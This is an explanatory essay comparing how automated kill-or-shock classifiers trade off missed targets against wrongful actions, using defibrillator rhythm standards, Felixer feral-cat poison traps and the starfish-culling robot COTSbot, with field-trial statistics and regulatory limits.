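| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (quivering with large waves) | Sensitivity above 90% | 200 | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a very fast beat that starts in the lower chambers) | Sensitivity above 75% | 50 | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | Specificity above 99% | 100 | 97% |
| Asystole | Specificity above 95% | 100 | 92% |
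| Other non-shockable rhythms | Specificity above 95% | 30 | 88% |

The test must include at least 300 non-shockable strips. There are no performance goals for fine ventricular fibrillation, which has smaller waves, or for slower ventricular tachycardia. Makers only report the machine's results on at least 25 strips of each. Doctors often disagree about these cases. Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, which reproduces an FDA summary from 2020, describes a test in which three doctors judged whether each strip called for a shock. They disagreed on 71% of the strips of unspecified ventricular tachycardia.

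The confidence limits are one-sided 90% limits. If a machine's true rate were exactly at the limit, it would have about a one in ten chance of scoring as well as it did. The required minimums follow roughly from the sample sizes. For example, a machine that detects 180 of 200 strips of coarse fibrillation has an observed sensitivity of 90% and a lower limit of about 87%.

A maker can therefore meet the 99% goal for normal rhythm without proving that the true specificity is 99%. At 90% confidence the rule of three becomes a rule of 2.3, so 100 strips without a mistake give a lower limit of 97.7%. With 100 strips, the smallest sample allowed, a machine would fail if it made a single mistake, because 99 out of 100 is not above 99%. Proving 99% would take 230 strips without a mistake. Philips tested the FR3 on 300 strips, and it classified all of them correctly, which gave a lower limit of 99.2%.

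Standards bodies later adopted the goals, which began as recommendations. They are now part of the testing for IEC 60601-2-4, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for defibrillators, which has a clause on the "rhythm recognition detector". A Philips manual lists the same figures as requirements of an American standard, AAMI DF80. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-2-4* (2019), the first amendment to the international standard requires a machine that includes CPR in its programmed sequence to interpret the ECG correctly 20 seconds after the minimum CPR interval. A second amendment followed in 2026. Its stated purpose, in a draft circulated by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2025), is to align the standard with newer general standards for medical electrical equipment.

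Researchers still judge new methods by the 1997 numbers. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* applies them to a program that removes chest-compression artefacts from the ECG, but it excludes cases where its two classifications disagree.

### Why specificity is higher than sensitivity

The goals allow a machine to miss almost 10% of coarse fibrillation but to flag fewer than 1% of normal rhythms as needing a shock. This seems to contradict the argument that a defibrillator should shock on fairly weak evidence. Krauthamer and colleagues explain that the goals reflect the risks and benefits of shocking each rhythm, and that a shock can disrupt a normal heartbeat. Nguyen and colleagues add that a wrongful shock may itself cause a cardiac arrest. *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* gives two cases where this matters: a person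 who has collapsed for some other reason and a patient whose heart an earlier shock has already restored.

A missed shock is dangerous too, but the machine can still deliver the shock later. The FDA puts the fall in survival at 7% to 10% for each minute before defibrillation, so a miss that the machine corrects after two minutes lowers the chance of survival by roughly 14% to 20%. That is serious, but less serious than a wrong shock that stops a heartbeat that was keeping the patient alive. Repeated misses do more harm, and the same features of a patient's ECG may cause the software to miss every time.

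High specificity may also reduce sensitivity only slightly, because most normal heartbeats look very different from fibrillation. The FR3 made no mistakes on 850 non-shockable strips and detected 98.7% of coarse fibrillation. If the two looked more alike, devices would have had to give up more sensitivity to meet the standard's specificity requirement.

A specificity of 95% is workable here because so many patients need a shock. Ventricular fibrillation is the first rhythm that rescuers record in 23% to 67% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, according to *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a machine's advice to shock would be right 84% of the time if 23% of patients had ventricular fibrillation, and 97% of the time if 67% did. This accuracy depends partly on the rescuers, who should attach the machine only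 to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

### Results in real emergencies

Several research teams have compared what defibrillators did in actual cardiac arrests with doctors' readings of the recordings. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covers arrests in Boston from 1995 to 1997. A paramedic and a doctor read each recording independently, and a medical director settled their disagreements. *Insufficient quality of public automated external defibrillator recordings* (Derkenne, Jost and colleagues, 2020) examines public machines used in greater Paris before rescue teams arrived.

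Didon and colleagues analyzed data from DEFI 2022, a clinical study of a new algorithm used by the Paris Fire Brigade. All 285 patients had a shockable rhythm at the first analysis. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, reviewed the same brigade's records of 349 cardiac arrests in people under 18. Employees of Schiller Médical, which makes the defibrillators, co-wrote both studies. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The diagnostic accuracy of a shock advisory algorithm in automated external defibrillators*, examined 3,941 analyses by three defibrillator models, including the FR3, and included recordings with artefacts.

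| Study | Shockable rhythms handled correctly | Non-shockable rhythms wrongly flagged or shocked | 95% upper bound on the wrongful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1995–1997 | 81.0% | 2 of about 2,760 | 0.2% |
| Derkenne and colleagues | 87.6% | 0.5% | – |
| Didon and colleagues | 94.9% | 10 of 1,720 | 1.0% |
| Menant and colleagues | 89.4% | 3 of 1,515 | 0.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | 97.1% | 4 of 2,912 | 0.3% |

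The bounds in the last column are calculated as if every strip were independent, so the true bounds are somewhat looser. Even so, wrongful shocks were rare in all five studies, and missed shocks were much more common. In Boston, 130 of the 132 errors were failures to shock a rhythm that needed it.

Three of the sensitivities are below 90%, but this does not show the machines failed the standard. The Boston figure includes rescuers' mistakes, and field samples can include fine fibrillation, for which the standard has no goal. In Cardiac Science's own field data, which covered 4,878 analyses after exclusions, the software detected more than 93% of coarse fibrillation but only 56% of fine fibrillation. It classified all 428 normal rhythms correctly.

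The results for children are good on wrongful shocks, but there is little data on missed ones. Menant and colleagues had 73 strips of ventricular fibrillation, far fewer than the 200 the goals require, and six of rapid ventricular tachycardia, of which the software caught two. There are no separate goals for children. All three wrongly flagged strips had unusually large T waves, the waves that follow each heartbeat, which the software had counted as extra beats. Menant and colleagues left out strips with artefacts, so their error rates apply to cleaner signals than rescuers often get.

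Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm on ECGs with artefacts, which the standards do not require. It detected artefacts in 23% of the periods it analyzed. In those periods, it caught 80 of 84 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock for none of the 687 non-shockable ones. This is reassuring, though by the rule of three the true rate of wrongful advice could still be as high as 0.4%. Of the periods with detected artefacts, 16% appear in neither the shockable nor the non-shockable group, compared with 9% of the rest. If the hardest recordings are among them, the results overstate the algorithm's accuracy. The algorithm also decided which periods had artefacts, so periods whose artefacts it missed were counted as artefact-free.

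The DEFI 2022 algorithm deals with artefacts by using a second analysis to check the first. The first starts about a minute into CPR, while compressions continue. It wrongly flagged 72 of 535 strips of asystole, a false positive rate of 13%, which would be unacceptable if each flag led to a shock. But a flag only makes the rescuer pause for a five-second analysis of the clean signal. That second analysis rejected all 72, and 42 of the 45 flags on other non-shockable rhythms. As a result of the false flags, 28% of patients had at least one needless pause, with a median of ten seconds without compressions. The early check allows a patient whose fibrillation has returned to get a shock after about one minute of CPR instead of two.

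Investigators can learn from an error only if the machine kept a usable record. Derkenne and colleagues recovered 182 recordings from the 258 patients on whom somebody had used a public defibrillator. The machines came from 12 manufacturers, and reading their recordings required 16 programs. The recorded time was accurate in only 48% of cases, and the researchers could not explain about half of the machines' wrong decisions because data were missing.

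### The rescuer's button

Fully automatic defibrillators deliver the shock themselves. A semi-automatic model classifies the rhythm and charges, then flashes a button until the rescuer presses it to deliver the shock. This step lets the rescuer first check that nobody is touching the patient, since a shock can also hurt a bystander. Rescuers seldom use it to check the machine's classification of the rhythm. The text-only version of the FR3 doesn't display the ECG, so its user can't compare the machine's advice with it.

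Relying on a person also creates new ways to miss a shock. In Boston, operator errors caused 70 of the 130 missed shocks (54%), machine errors caused 55, and five were unclassified. The operator errors include other mistakes in handling the machine besides failing to press the button. Without the operator errors, sensitivity would have been about 91% instead of 81%.

The FDA's Powerheart summary reports 19 deaths in complaints that Cardiac Science recorded about its machines between January 2014 and August 2016. The company concluded that in five cases the user had pressed the shock button before it started flashing, so the machine delivered no shock. In 11 others the user had not properly removed the pads from their liner, and the last three involved damaged speakers. The company investigated its own products, and the summary does not give the number of rescues in that period, so these deaths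 cannot yield an error rate. They do show that a correct classification is not enough if the rescuer cannot carry out the next step. With a fully automatic model, the user would not have had to press a button but would still have had to place the pads correctly.

The Jewel, a wearable defibrillator, has the opposite default and delivers a shock unless the patient defers it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* explains that the device's software must classify a set number of consecutive ECG segments as shockable before it sounds an alarm. It then continues its analysis and waits another eight seconds before delivering the shock. A patient alert enough to defer the shock is very unlikely to be in ventricular fibrillation, so the patient's response is also a check on the classifier.

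## Traps that identify and poison feral cats

Few of the things that pass a Felixer trap are cats, whereas many of the heart rhythms that a defibrillator analyzes call for a shock. In a three-year trial in Western Australian forest, feral cats caused only 1.2% of the traps' detections. The trap classifies a target and fires within about a fifth of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve the shot. The safeguards for other animals are therefore the sensors, a dose that many of them can survive, and rules about where the trap may be placed.

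### How the machine picks out a cat

The Felixer has four laser range-finders, arranged in a diamond, that measure the distance to any object that breaks their beams. The left and right beams are activation beams, and an animal must break both at once before the machine will fire. The top and bottom beams are blocking beams, which prevent firing when broken. According to *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019), an animal qualifies as a target only if its body is more than 25 cm long and between 23 and 46 cm high, with more than 6 cm of clear space under its belly.

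The top beam rules out people, upright kangaroos and larger dogs. If anything blocks it, the machine shuts down for a minute, in case a tall animal then crouches below the beam. The bottom beam rules out animals with short legs, such as wombats and possums, whose bellies block it for longer than a walking cat's legs would.

The animal must also be side-on, so that the gel lands on its flank. The machine compares the distances at which the animal broke the two activation beams and does not fire if they differ by more than 30 cm. The last test is speed. A cat or fox usually takes between 0.25 and 0.6 seconds to pass between the beams, while kangaroos and wallabies are typically slower or faster.

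If the animal passes every test, the machine fires poisonous gel at 60 metres a second, fast enough to hit a walking cat four metres away. Each cartridge now holds 8 mg of the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), which stops the body from producing energy. A cat usually dies within hours of licking the gel off its fur. The machine cannot fire again for two minutes.

This classifier uses a set of limits on size, shape and speed instead of a single confidence threshold, and the operator can tighten or loosen the limits together. The conservative setting sets stricter limits on height, speed and leg movement, and suits places with many other animals. The standard and aggressive settings catch more cats but make more mistakes.

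Older models photograph each passing animal only as a record. Newer models also use the camera to identify the animal, as Chambers, Wayne and colleagues (2023) explain in *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*. Image recognition can use features that the four beams cannot measure, such as the shape of the head. It may also help identify cats that walk too slowly for the speed test.

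None of the laser tests can distinguish a feral cat from a pet. Read and colleagues therefore kept their machines at least five kilometres from any house. They were also developing a collar tag that would disable a nearby Felixer, but the tag would protect only pets wearing one.

### What happened in the field

Read and colleagues tested Felixers at five sites in South Australia, mostly with the firing mechanism disabled. The machines identified 82% of 66 cat passes as targets. Of the 12 passes they missed, six were at too sharp an angle and five were at a spot where sloping ground interfered with the bottom beam. In the last, the cat was too small to break both activation beams.

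The machines made no mistakes on 269 people and 226 vehicles, but they misidentified 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 11 of 62 poultry, 8 of 189 kangaroos and 2 of 25 dogs. Most of the wallaby errors came from a single installation where nobody had cleared away a rock that was blocking the bottom sensor, which shows that a classifier's error rate can depend on how it is set up.

The next trial used live poison. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, put 20 machines in a fenced 26-square-kilometre paddock in the South Australian desert for six weeks. The machines fired on 33 of 43 cat passes (77%) and on none of the 1,024 other passes. The number of cats fell from about 48 to about 17.

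By the rule of three, no errors in 1,024 passes gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of wrongful firings. But only 547 of those passes were by animals that the researchers could identify, and the rest were vehicles, people and unclear images. The bound is 0.55% for the identified animals alone and 1.8% for the 165 burrowing bettongs, which are small marsupials. All of these bounds are too low because the passes were not independent. Two machines recorded 78% of the birds, many of which repeatedly stood in front of the sensors.

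The machines did much worse in Tasmania. In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) ran them without poison at nine field sites and two wildlife parks there, and at one reserve in New South Wales. The Felixers identified 48% of cat passes as targets, but also 23.1% of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils, an endangered marsupial whose size, shape and gait are similar to a cat's. They also wrongly identified three of 25 wombat passes (12%) as targets, though with so few passes the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

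The machines mistook quolls for cats in only one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 by eastern quolls. The researchers had expected more trouble with quolls, which are also cat-like marsupial carnivores. Spotted-tailed quolls weigh about as much as a cat, but their legs are shorter, so their bodies probably block the bottom beam. Most of the quolls also ran past, while cats typically walked. Testing in South Australia could not have revealed the problem with devils, because no wild devils live there.

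Later trials lasted longer, and the machines fired at a smaller share of cats. In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) used up to nine machines at a time for 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert. On the conservative setting, the machines fired at 20% to 23% of passing cats. On the standard setting, which has looser limits, they fired at 40% to 43%, but the share of kangaroo passes that triggered a firing rose from 0.41% to 2.25%.

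The model with image recognition fired at 44% of 123 passing cats and at nothing else. This is promising, but does not yet prove that the camera reduces errors. The older models fired wrongly 11 times in 4,723 nights. At that rate, they would average between one and two errors over the newer model's 601 nights, with about a one in four chance of making none.

Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, tested an older Felixer without image recognition in the forests of Western Australia. On the conservative setting, it identified cats as targets on 52% of their passes when it carried no poison, but on only 31% when it did. The researchers are unsure why, but a likely reason is that a trap without poison can count the same easily identified cat many times, while a trap with poison kills it. If so, trials without poison overstate how many cats a working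 trap will hit.

A trap can work even if it misses most cats on any one pass, because many of them come back. If a machine fires at 20% of passes and the passes are independent, it has an 89% chance of firing at least once at a cat that walks by ten times. The chance of a wrongful firing also grows with repeated passes. A devil that passed a machine three times would have a 55% chance of being dosed with gel, though Rickards and colleagues saw only two of 38 recognizable wild devils more than once.

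Misses are not really independent, however. Pedler and colleagues used Felixers to remove a small cat from a fenced reserve for native animals, and the machines photographed it six times before one fired on the seventh pass. A failed shot can also make the next attempt harder. In one part of their trial, the researchers knew of 24 cats that survived a firing. In 18 of those cases, somebody had loaded too few cartridges, so the machine made a loud noise but released no gel. One of these cats lived near the machines for another nine months, but they never photographed it again.

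John Read heads the company that develops and sells the Felixer. He co-wrote the reports on all of these trials except the Western Australian one, whose report he reviewed. His involvement is a reason for caution, though he also co-wrote the report on the Tasmanian trial, which had the worst results for the device.

### The 5% criterion and the 0.5% limit

Before their trial, Moseby and colleagues set two criteria for success, which they first describe as more than 60% activation by targets and less than 5% "non-target activations". The second could mean that fewer than 5% of firings are at the wrong animal, but when they report the results, they state it as firing on less than 5% of non-target passes.

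In that paddock, the machines could have fired at 51 harmless passers-by and still met the criterion based on passes. With 33 firings at cats, a limit of 5% of firings would have allowed only one wrongful firing. There were none, so the machines met the criterion on both readings, but the difference would matter a great deal at a site where they performed worse.

Rickards and colleagues also used 5%, but as a threshold for further study rather than a ban. If the machines wrongly identified more than 5% of passes by a particular species, the researchers calculated how many cartridges it would take to kill an animal of that species. Neither paper derives the 5% from the harm that a mistake does. Moseby and colleagues explain only that they wanted very high specificity so that people could use the device near towns or threatened species.

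The limit that binds operators is ten times stricter. According to Wayne and colleagues, a 2023 leaflet from the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), the federal regulator, caps false firings at 0.5% of all images of non-target animals. Species with a high tolerance of 1080 do not count. Like the later version of Moseby's criterion, this is a limit on passes, so it does not control how often the trap is right when it fires. The trials with live poison show the difference:

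| Trial | Firings at cats and foxes | Other firings | Other firings as a share of non-target passes | Other firings as a share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moseby and colleagues | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Pedler and colleagues | 293 | 11 | 0.07% | 3.6% |
| Wayne and colleagues, conservative setting | 66 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Wayne and colleagues, standard setting | 19 | 7 | 0.43% | 27% |

In the last of these trials, more than a quarter of the firings were at the wrong animal, even though the machines did not fire on 99.6% of passes by non-target animals. The share of mistaken firings was high because the base rate of targets was low, with 46 recorded passes by cats and foxes and 1,645 by other animals. Six of the seven mistaken firings were at woylies (a kind of bettong) and western grey kangaroos. Both species were exempt, so the official error rate counted only the seventh firing and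 was one in 1,645, or 0.06%.

The limit also pools all species, so common animals that look nothing like a cat can mask a high error rate for a rare animal that resembles one. Suppose a Tasmanian site produced 2,000 images of non-target animals, 40 of them devils, and the machine made mistakes only on devils. At the error rate Rickards and colleagues found, it would fire at about nine of the 40. That is 0.45% of the 2,000 images, so the site would comply. The 1997 defibrillator goals avoid this problem by setting a separate figure for each type of rhythm.

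A Felixer's location can determine whether it meets the error limit. Wayne and colleagues deliberately placed some unarmed Felixers near thickets full of tammar wallabies, and the machines wrongly identified two wallabies as targets in 133 non-target passes, an error rate of 1.5%, or three times the limit. At another site, the same model on the same setting had an error rate of 0.1%, counted the same way.

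Small tests prove little about a limit of 0.5%, since it takes 600 passes without a mistake to show that the true error rate is below it. The Western Australian team needed at least 100 detections of the numbat, a small endangered marsupial, to judge the machine safe for the species. A hundred detections with no errors would only have ruled out rates above 3%. The team recorded 793 at Perth Zoo, and the machine identified no numbat as a target. This would put the rate below 0.4% if the passes were independent, but passes by zoo animals in front of the same two machines over a week are not close to independent.

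### The dose as a second barrier

A wrongful firing kills only if the animal licks off the gel and the dose is large enough for its weight. The median lethal dose of a poison is the amount per kilogram of body weight that kills half the animals that receive it. Dividing the 8 mg in a cartridge by that figure gives the body weight at which one cartridge is a median lethal dose. A cartridge exceeds the median lethal dose for lighter animals.

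The doses below for devils, wombats and eastern grey kangaroos come from Rickards and colleagues, and the dose for red kangaroos comes from Read and colleagues. The other figures are from Wayne and colleagues, except that the two papers give very different values for tammar wallabies.

| Animal | Median lethal dose (mg per kg) | Weight at which 8 mg is that dose |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or dingo | 0.11 | 73 kg |
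| Eastern grey kangaroo | 0.29 | 28 kg |
| Tammar wallaby (Read and colleagues) | 0.30 | 27 kg |
| Feral cat | 0.35 | 23 kg |
| Common wombat | 1.5 | 5.3 kg |
| Red kangaroo | 3.2 | 2.5 kg |
| Tasmanian devil | 4.2 | 1.9 kg |
| Tammar wallaby (Wayne and colleagues) | 9.4 | 0.9 kg |
| Western grey kangaroo | 47 | 0.2 kg |
| Woylie | 115 | 0.07 kg |

An average feral cat weighs 4.4 kg, so one cartridge holds about five times its median lethal dose. For a devil, one cartridge is a median lethal dose at a body weight of 1.9 kg. Devils become independent at about 2.5 kg, so grown devils are fairly well protected from a single hit. Wombats have the same protection once they weigh more than 5.3 kg. Many eastern grey kangaroos do not, because any that weighs less than 28 kg could receive more than a median lethal dose. Red and western grey kangaroos are far less sensitive to the poison.

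The dose does not protect dogs, so the sensors are their only protection. A medium-sized or large dog usually breaks the top beam, but a small one may not. One of the two dogs that Read's machines misidentified was a pug.

The two entries for tammar wallabies differ by a factor of about 30. Read and colleagues worked in South Australia, while Wayne and colleagues studied a western subspecies. Some native plants contain 1080, and Australian animals that evolved alongside them tolerate it better, so tolerance may vary with where those plants grow. The figures for brush-tailed possums differ even more, at 0.67 mg per kg in one paper and 117.5 mg per kg for the south-western subspecies in the other. A regulator who exempts a species because it tolerates 1080 in one region could expose it to a lethal dose in another.

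A young devil of 2.5 kg that licked off a whole cartridge would take in about three quarters of the median lethal dose, which could still kill some individuals. Two cartridges would exceed the median lethal dose for any devil under 3.8 kg if the second hit came before the body cleared the first dose, which takes eight to 24 hours. Rickards and colleagues warn that a surviving devil may suffer seizures, retching and loss of coordination, and is more vulnerable to cars, dogs and other devils while ill.

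However, the calculation assumes that the animal swallows all the gel, and many do not. In Western Australia, the gel only partly hit the tails of the four woylies that the armed machines fired at. The device can rely on cats to groom themselves thoroughly, but Read and colleagues expect that malleefowl, which are large ground-dwelling birds, would not preen enough to take in a full dose.

### Permits, training and test runs

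Australia regulates the Felixer mainly through its poison. During the early trials, the APVMA's permit required operators to run the Felixer without poison for two weeks at each site before arming it. The authority registered the device in late 2022. Operators must complete an accreditation package before they can get cartridges, and follow the federal label and the rules of their state or territory, according to Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool*.

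The New South Wales EPA sets the state's rules in its *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022*. Before an operator may take any cartridges, a trained control officer must assess the risks at the site and decide whether the operator should have them. The operator must give at least 72 hours' notice to every landholder with a boundary within a kilometre, repeat it every six months, and warn them that the device may poison pets and working dogs. Signs must stand at the entrances and every five kilometres along public roads that border or cross the area. A company that breaks the order faces a fine of up to A$120,000, and an individual up to A$60,000.

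The order sets no error rate and does not mention software. Yet the machines in Pedler and colleagues' trial received 11 software upgrades in 30 months, some of which changed how they identified targets. The researchers think such changes explain why their machines fired at a smaller share of cats than machines in earlier trials did. As with defibrillators, evidence about one version may not hold for the next. The state's parks service added its own restriction, allowing only the conservative setting for the first 24 months of the trial.

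Victoria approved the device in November 2025, but only for killing feral cats on certain Crown land. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that a senior manager of the land must first get a permit from Agriculture Victoria.

The number of cartridges also limits the total harm, though it doesn't make any single decision more accurate. The magazine can hold 20, but Wayne and colleagues loaded no more than eight and count this among the safety provisions. If a sensor fails, the machine can fire at most eight times before somebody reloads it. At the Tasmanian error rate, only about 35 devil passes would use up the eight cartridges.

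Running a machine without poison can show where not to put it. Before arming the Felixers for their last trial, Wayne and colleagues moved one away from a spot where woylies were so common that mistakes were likely. Rickards and colleagues recommend surveying the species at each site first, and suggest using the device to clear cats from islands that have no devils. Changing the season in which the device is used would help less, because devils now breed over a longer part of the year, so young devils small enough to be at greater risk are present for more of the year.

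### Baits, leghold traps and shooting

The Felixer's accuracy looks better when compared with the methods it could replace. A poisoned meat bait has no classifier, so it can kill any animal that eats it and does not tolerate the dose. The APVMA began reviewing 1080 in 2002 because of concerns about the poisoning of other animals, and ended the process with its *Sodium Fluoroacetate Final Review Report and Regulatory Decision*. The APVMA's *Eradicat label*, for a feral cat bait, tells users not to feed the baits to non-target mammals, birds or reptiles, but nobody controls which animals pick up a bait once it is on the ground.

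Wayne and colleagues compared the Felixer with unpublished results for other methods in the same forests. Cats took about one in a thousand Eradicat baits, while other animals took between 67% and 88%. More than half of the whole baits that animals removed went to woylies and possums, whose local populations tolerate 1080 well. Western quolls are more sensitive, and up to 10% of the 78 that took baits may have died. At the Strzelecki Desert site, birds removed 57.5% of the baits laid for foxes and wild dogs, and the foxes and dogs ate none.

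Leghold traps caught a cat on 0.6% of trap nights and a native animal on 4.8%, even though experienced trappers had set them on raised platforms to avoid catching native animals. Of the native animals caught, 45% had injuries and 12% died. Wayne and colleagues report rates of 0.8% for cats and 0.1% for non-target animals for the Felixer on its standard setting. The non-target rate excludes the exempt species. Including all seven wrongful firings raises it to 1.1%, still less than a quarter of the leghold traps' rate for native animals, and the researchers expected none of the seven to be lethal.

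These comparisons are limited because the trials took place in different years and a night with one trap is not equivalent to one bait. Aircraft can spread baits over areas where nobody could install and service enough Felixers. In the Western Australian forest, eight machines covered about 14,000 hectares at a time, and cat detections fell significantly relative to an untreated area in only one of four trials. New cats can quickly replace the dead ones. The desert paddock, where cat numbers fell by almost two thirds, was fenced and had far more machines per hectare.

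A professional shooter is a closer match, because a shooter also identifies each animal before killing it. Pedler and colleagues put the cost of shooting at A$299 per cat in one campaign and A$571 in another, when cats were scarcer. The Felixers cost A$274 per cat in one month and A$597 in the next, but these figures count cats fired at, some of which may have survived. A Felixer can work every night in any weather, although faults disabled the three models in that trial for between 15% and 18% of the time.

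In New Zealand, developers have also built automatic traps that use a camera to identify an animal before killing it. The country's only native land mammals are bats. Possums, rats, stoats and feral cats are introduced pests, so the main animals to protect on the ground are pets and birds such as kiwi and weka. Telling a bird from a stoat should be easier than telling a devil from a cat. But a trap that kills with a mechanical blow lacks the Felixer's second barrier against classifier errors, which is an animal's tolerance of the poison.

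### The cat's death

Opponents of 1080 object to the way it kills. Improving the classifier would not address that objection, because a trap that never misidentified an animal would still kill cats the same way.

Read and colleagues argue that the death is relatively humane. The poison also inhibits nerve and brain function, which they say reduces an animal's ability to feel pain. They cite an earlier study in which 24 fatally poisoned cats became lethargic without apparent pain. Two cats they filmed in a pen were motionless within six hours and dead within ten, with no visible signs of distress.

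Two cats are a very small sample, and an animal that lies still may be suffering. The seizures and retching that Rickards and colleagues list for smaller doses are also hard to reconcile with a gentle decline. Death can also be slow. Wayne and colleagues cite a trial on Kangaroo Island in which eight collared cats died between 1 hour 41 minutes and more than 25 hours after the machine fired.

Defenders of the device can cite Rickards and colleagues, who report that cats contributed to most of Australia's 30 extinctions of native mammals since European settlement, and that methods that leave the cats alive take a great deal of effort for limited benefit. This is a case for killing cats, but not necessarily with this poison. Where a shooter can get close enough, a shot that kills at once would spare the cat hours of dying.

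A larger dose is better for the cat's welfare because it kills faster, but it puts other animals at greater risk. The early trials used 12 mg to kill cats faster, and Read and colleagues considered that dose optimal. But 12 mg is a median lethal dose for a 2.9 kg devil, an 8 kg wombat or a 41 kg eastern grey kangaroo. With the current 8 mg dose, a cat may take longer to die, but a young devil that has just left its mother has a better chance of surviving if the trap poisons it by mistake.

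## Robots that kill starfish, sea lice and weeds

A Felixer may carry only eight cartridges, but a pair of lasers in a Norwegian salmon cage can fire 20,000 times a day at what the software classifies as lice. A mistaken laser pulse or a burned lettuce seedling is a far smaller loss than a poisoned koala, but these machines act so often that the losses can add up without anyone noticing each one.

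### How COTSbot recognizes a starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish are native to the Great Barrier Reef, but during outbreaks they eat coral faster than it grows back. Divers used to need more than ten injections to kill each starfish. In 2014 researchers at James Cook University introduced a method that takes only one injection of bile salts, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) page *Eliminating invasive reef species*. A robot could manage a single injection, so QUT engineers Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub built COTSbot, an underwater vehicle 1.35 metres long.

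Dunbabin had worked on detection for years. In *Toward Robust Image Detection of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish for Autonomous Population Monitoring*, Clement, Dunbabin and Wyeth (2005) tried to detect the starfish by the texture of its thorns. Their program recorded whether each pixel's neighbours were lighter or darker than it, then compared the patterns with 12 samples of starfish and 15 of coral and other surfaces. In a test on 80 photographs, it was right 65% of the time about whether a starfish was present. The paper also reports 31% false positives, but it is unclear whether that is a share of the photographs or of the detections.

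COTSbot learned from photographs and divers' videos. *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes its classifier, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. As the camera moves, a tracking program keeps many estimates of the starfish's position and gives more weight to those where the classifier gives a high probability of a starfish.

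The robot sees best from 1.1 metres above the reef, but its arm reaches only 0.9 metres, so it drops down, injects the starfish and rises again. This takes about five seconds, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. The robot carries enough poison for about 200 injections.

### The 99.4% figure

QUT states that its robots detect the starfish with 99.4% accuracy, but gives no test set and does not break down the errors. Scientific American's *A Starfish-Killing, Artificially Intelligent Robot* attributes the figure to laboratory tests. Dayoub and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. The engineers had tried 3D-printed starfish, but the software rejected them, so the engineers covered the floor with photographic stickers.

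Scientific American writes that the robot "correctly identified its target" 99.4% of the time. If that figure is sensitivity, it gives no information about wrongful injections. If it is overall accuracy, it doesn't show how many of the errors were missed starfish and how many were wrongful injections. Suppose a robot examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them starfish, and makes 60 errors. If all 60 are misses, it kills only 40 starfish but injects nothing else. If all 60 are false positives, it kills every starfish but also injects 60 other objects, more than a third of its total injections.

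*The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the reef itself for a newer system, which finds starfish but does not inject them. A boat tows the system's cameras on a sled three to five metres above the reef. A classifier trained mostly on pictures from other equipment scored 64% for single images on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. After training on about 8,000 more labelled examples from the sled's cameras, it scored 87%.

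When the software could follow a starfish across several images, it found about 92% of the 61 in the test set, and 93% of its detections were right. With only 61 starfish, the true miss rate could be about 16%, twice the observed rate. These results show how much a score can depend on the camera and the training pictures, but they don't disprove the 99.4%, because the sled's cameras are further from the reef than COTSbot's.

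### From approval to autonomy

COTSbot's developers gave it control in stages. Its first sea trials, in sheltered Moreton Bay, tested its mechanical parts and navigation, according to QUT (2015). In later trials, a cable connected the robot to a boat, and researchers watched through its cameras, checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection. Once it had worked well under supervision, they let it inject without approval while they monitored it, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*.

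The approval stage lets researchers test the classifier in real conditions while a person can still stop a wrongful injection. Unlike a Felixer in camera-only mode, the robot also performs the action, once a person approves it. To show that fewer than 1% of proposed injections are wrong, the researchers would need about 300 in a row without an error, by the rule of three. That is one and a half full loads of poison, so the test is feasible. It would not measure missed starfish, because a person who checks only proposals doesn't see what the robot ignored. Cosmos doesn't report how many proposals the researchers checked or what score the robot had to reach.

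The robot could also leave doubtful cases alone. When unsure, it takes a photograph for a person to check later, and the developers add the answer to its training data, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016). If it misses a starfish this way, a robot or diver may find it on another day.

### Why divers still do the culling

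At the start of 2016, Scientific American expected COTSbot to begin patrolling the reef that winter. Ten years later, neither COTSbot nor RangerBot, its smaller and cheaper successor, appears to be in routine use for culling. In January 2026 the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority described a program of six vessels, each with six to ten divers who inject the starfish with vinegar or bile salts.

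Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no mention of RangerBot injecting starfish after 2018, and no video of RangerBot or COTSbot doing so. Dunn works for a company that makes rival underwater drones, but human divers currently do the injecting according to QUT's own page too. ASME's earlier article reports that COTSbot had injected many starfish in several hundred runs, so it seems to have worked at least in trials.

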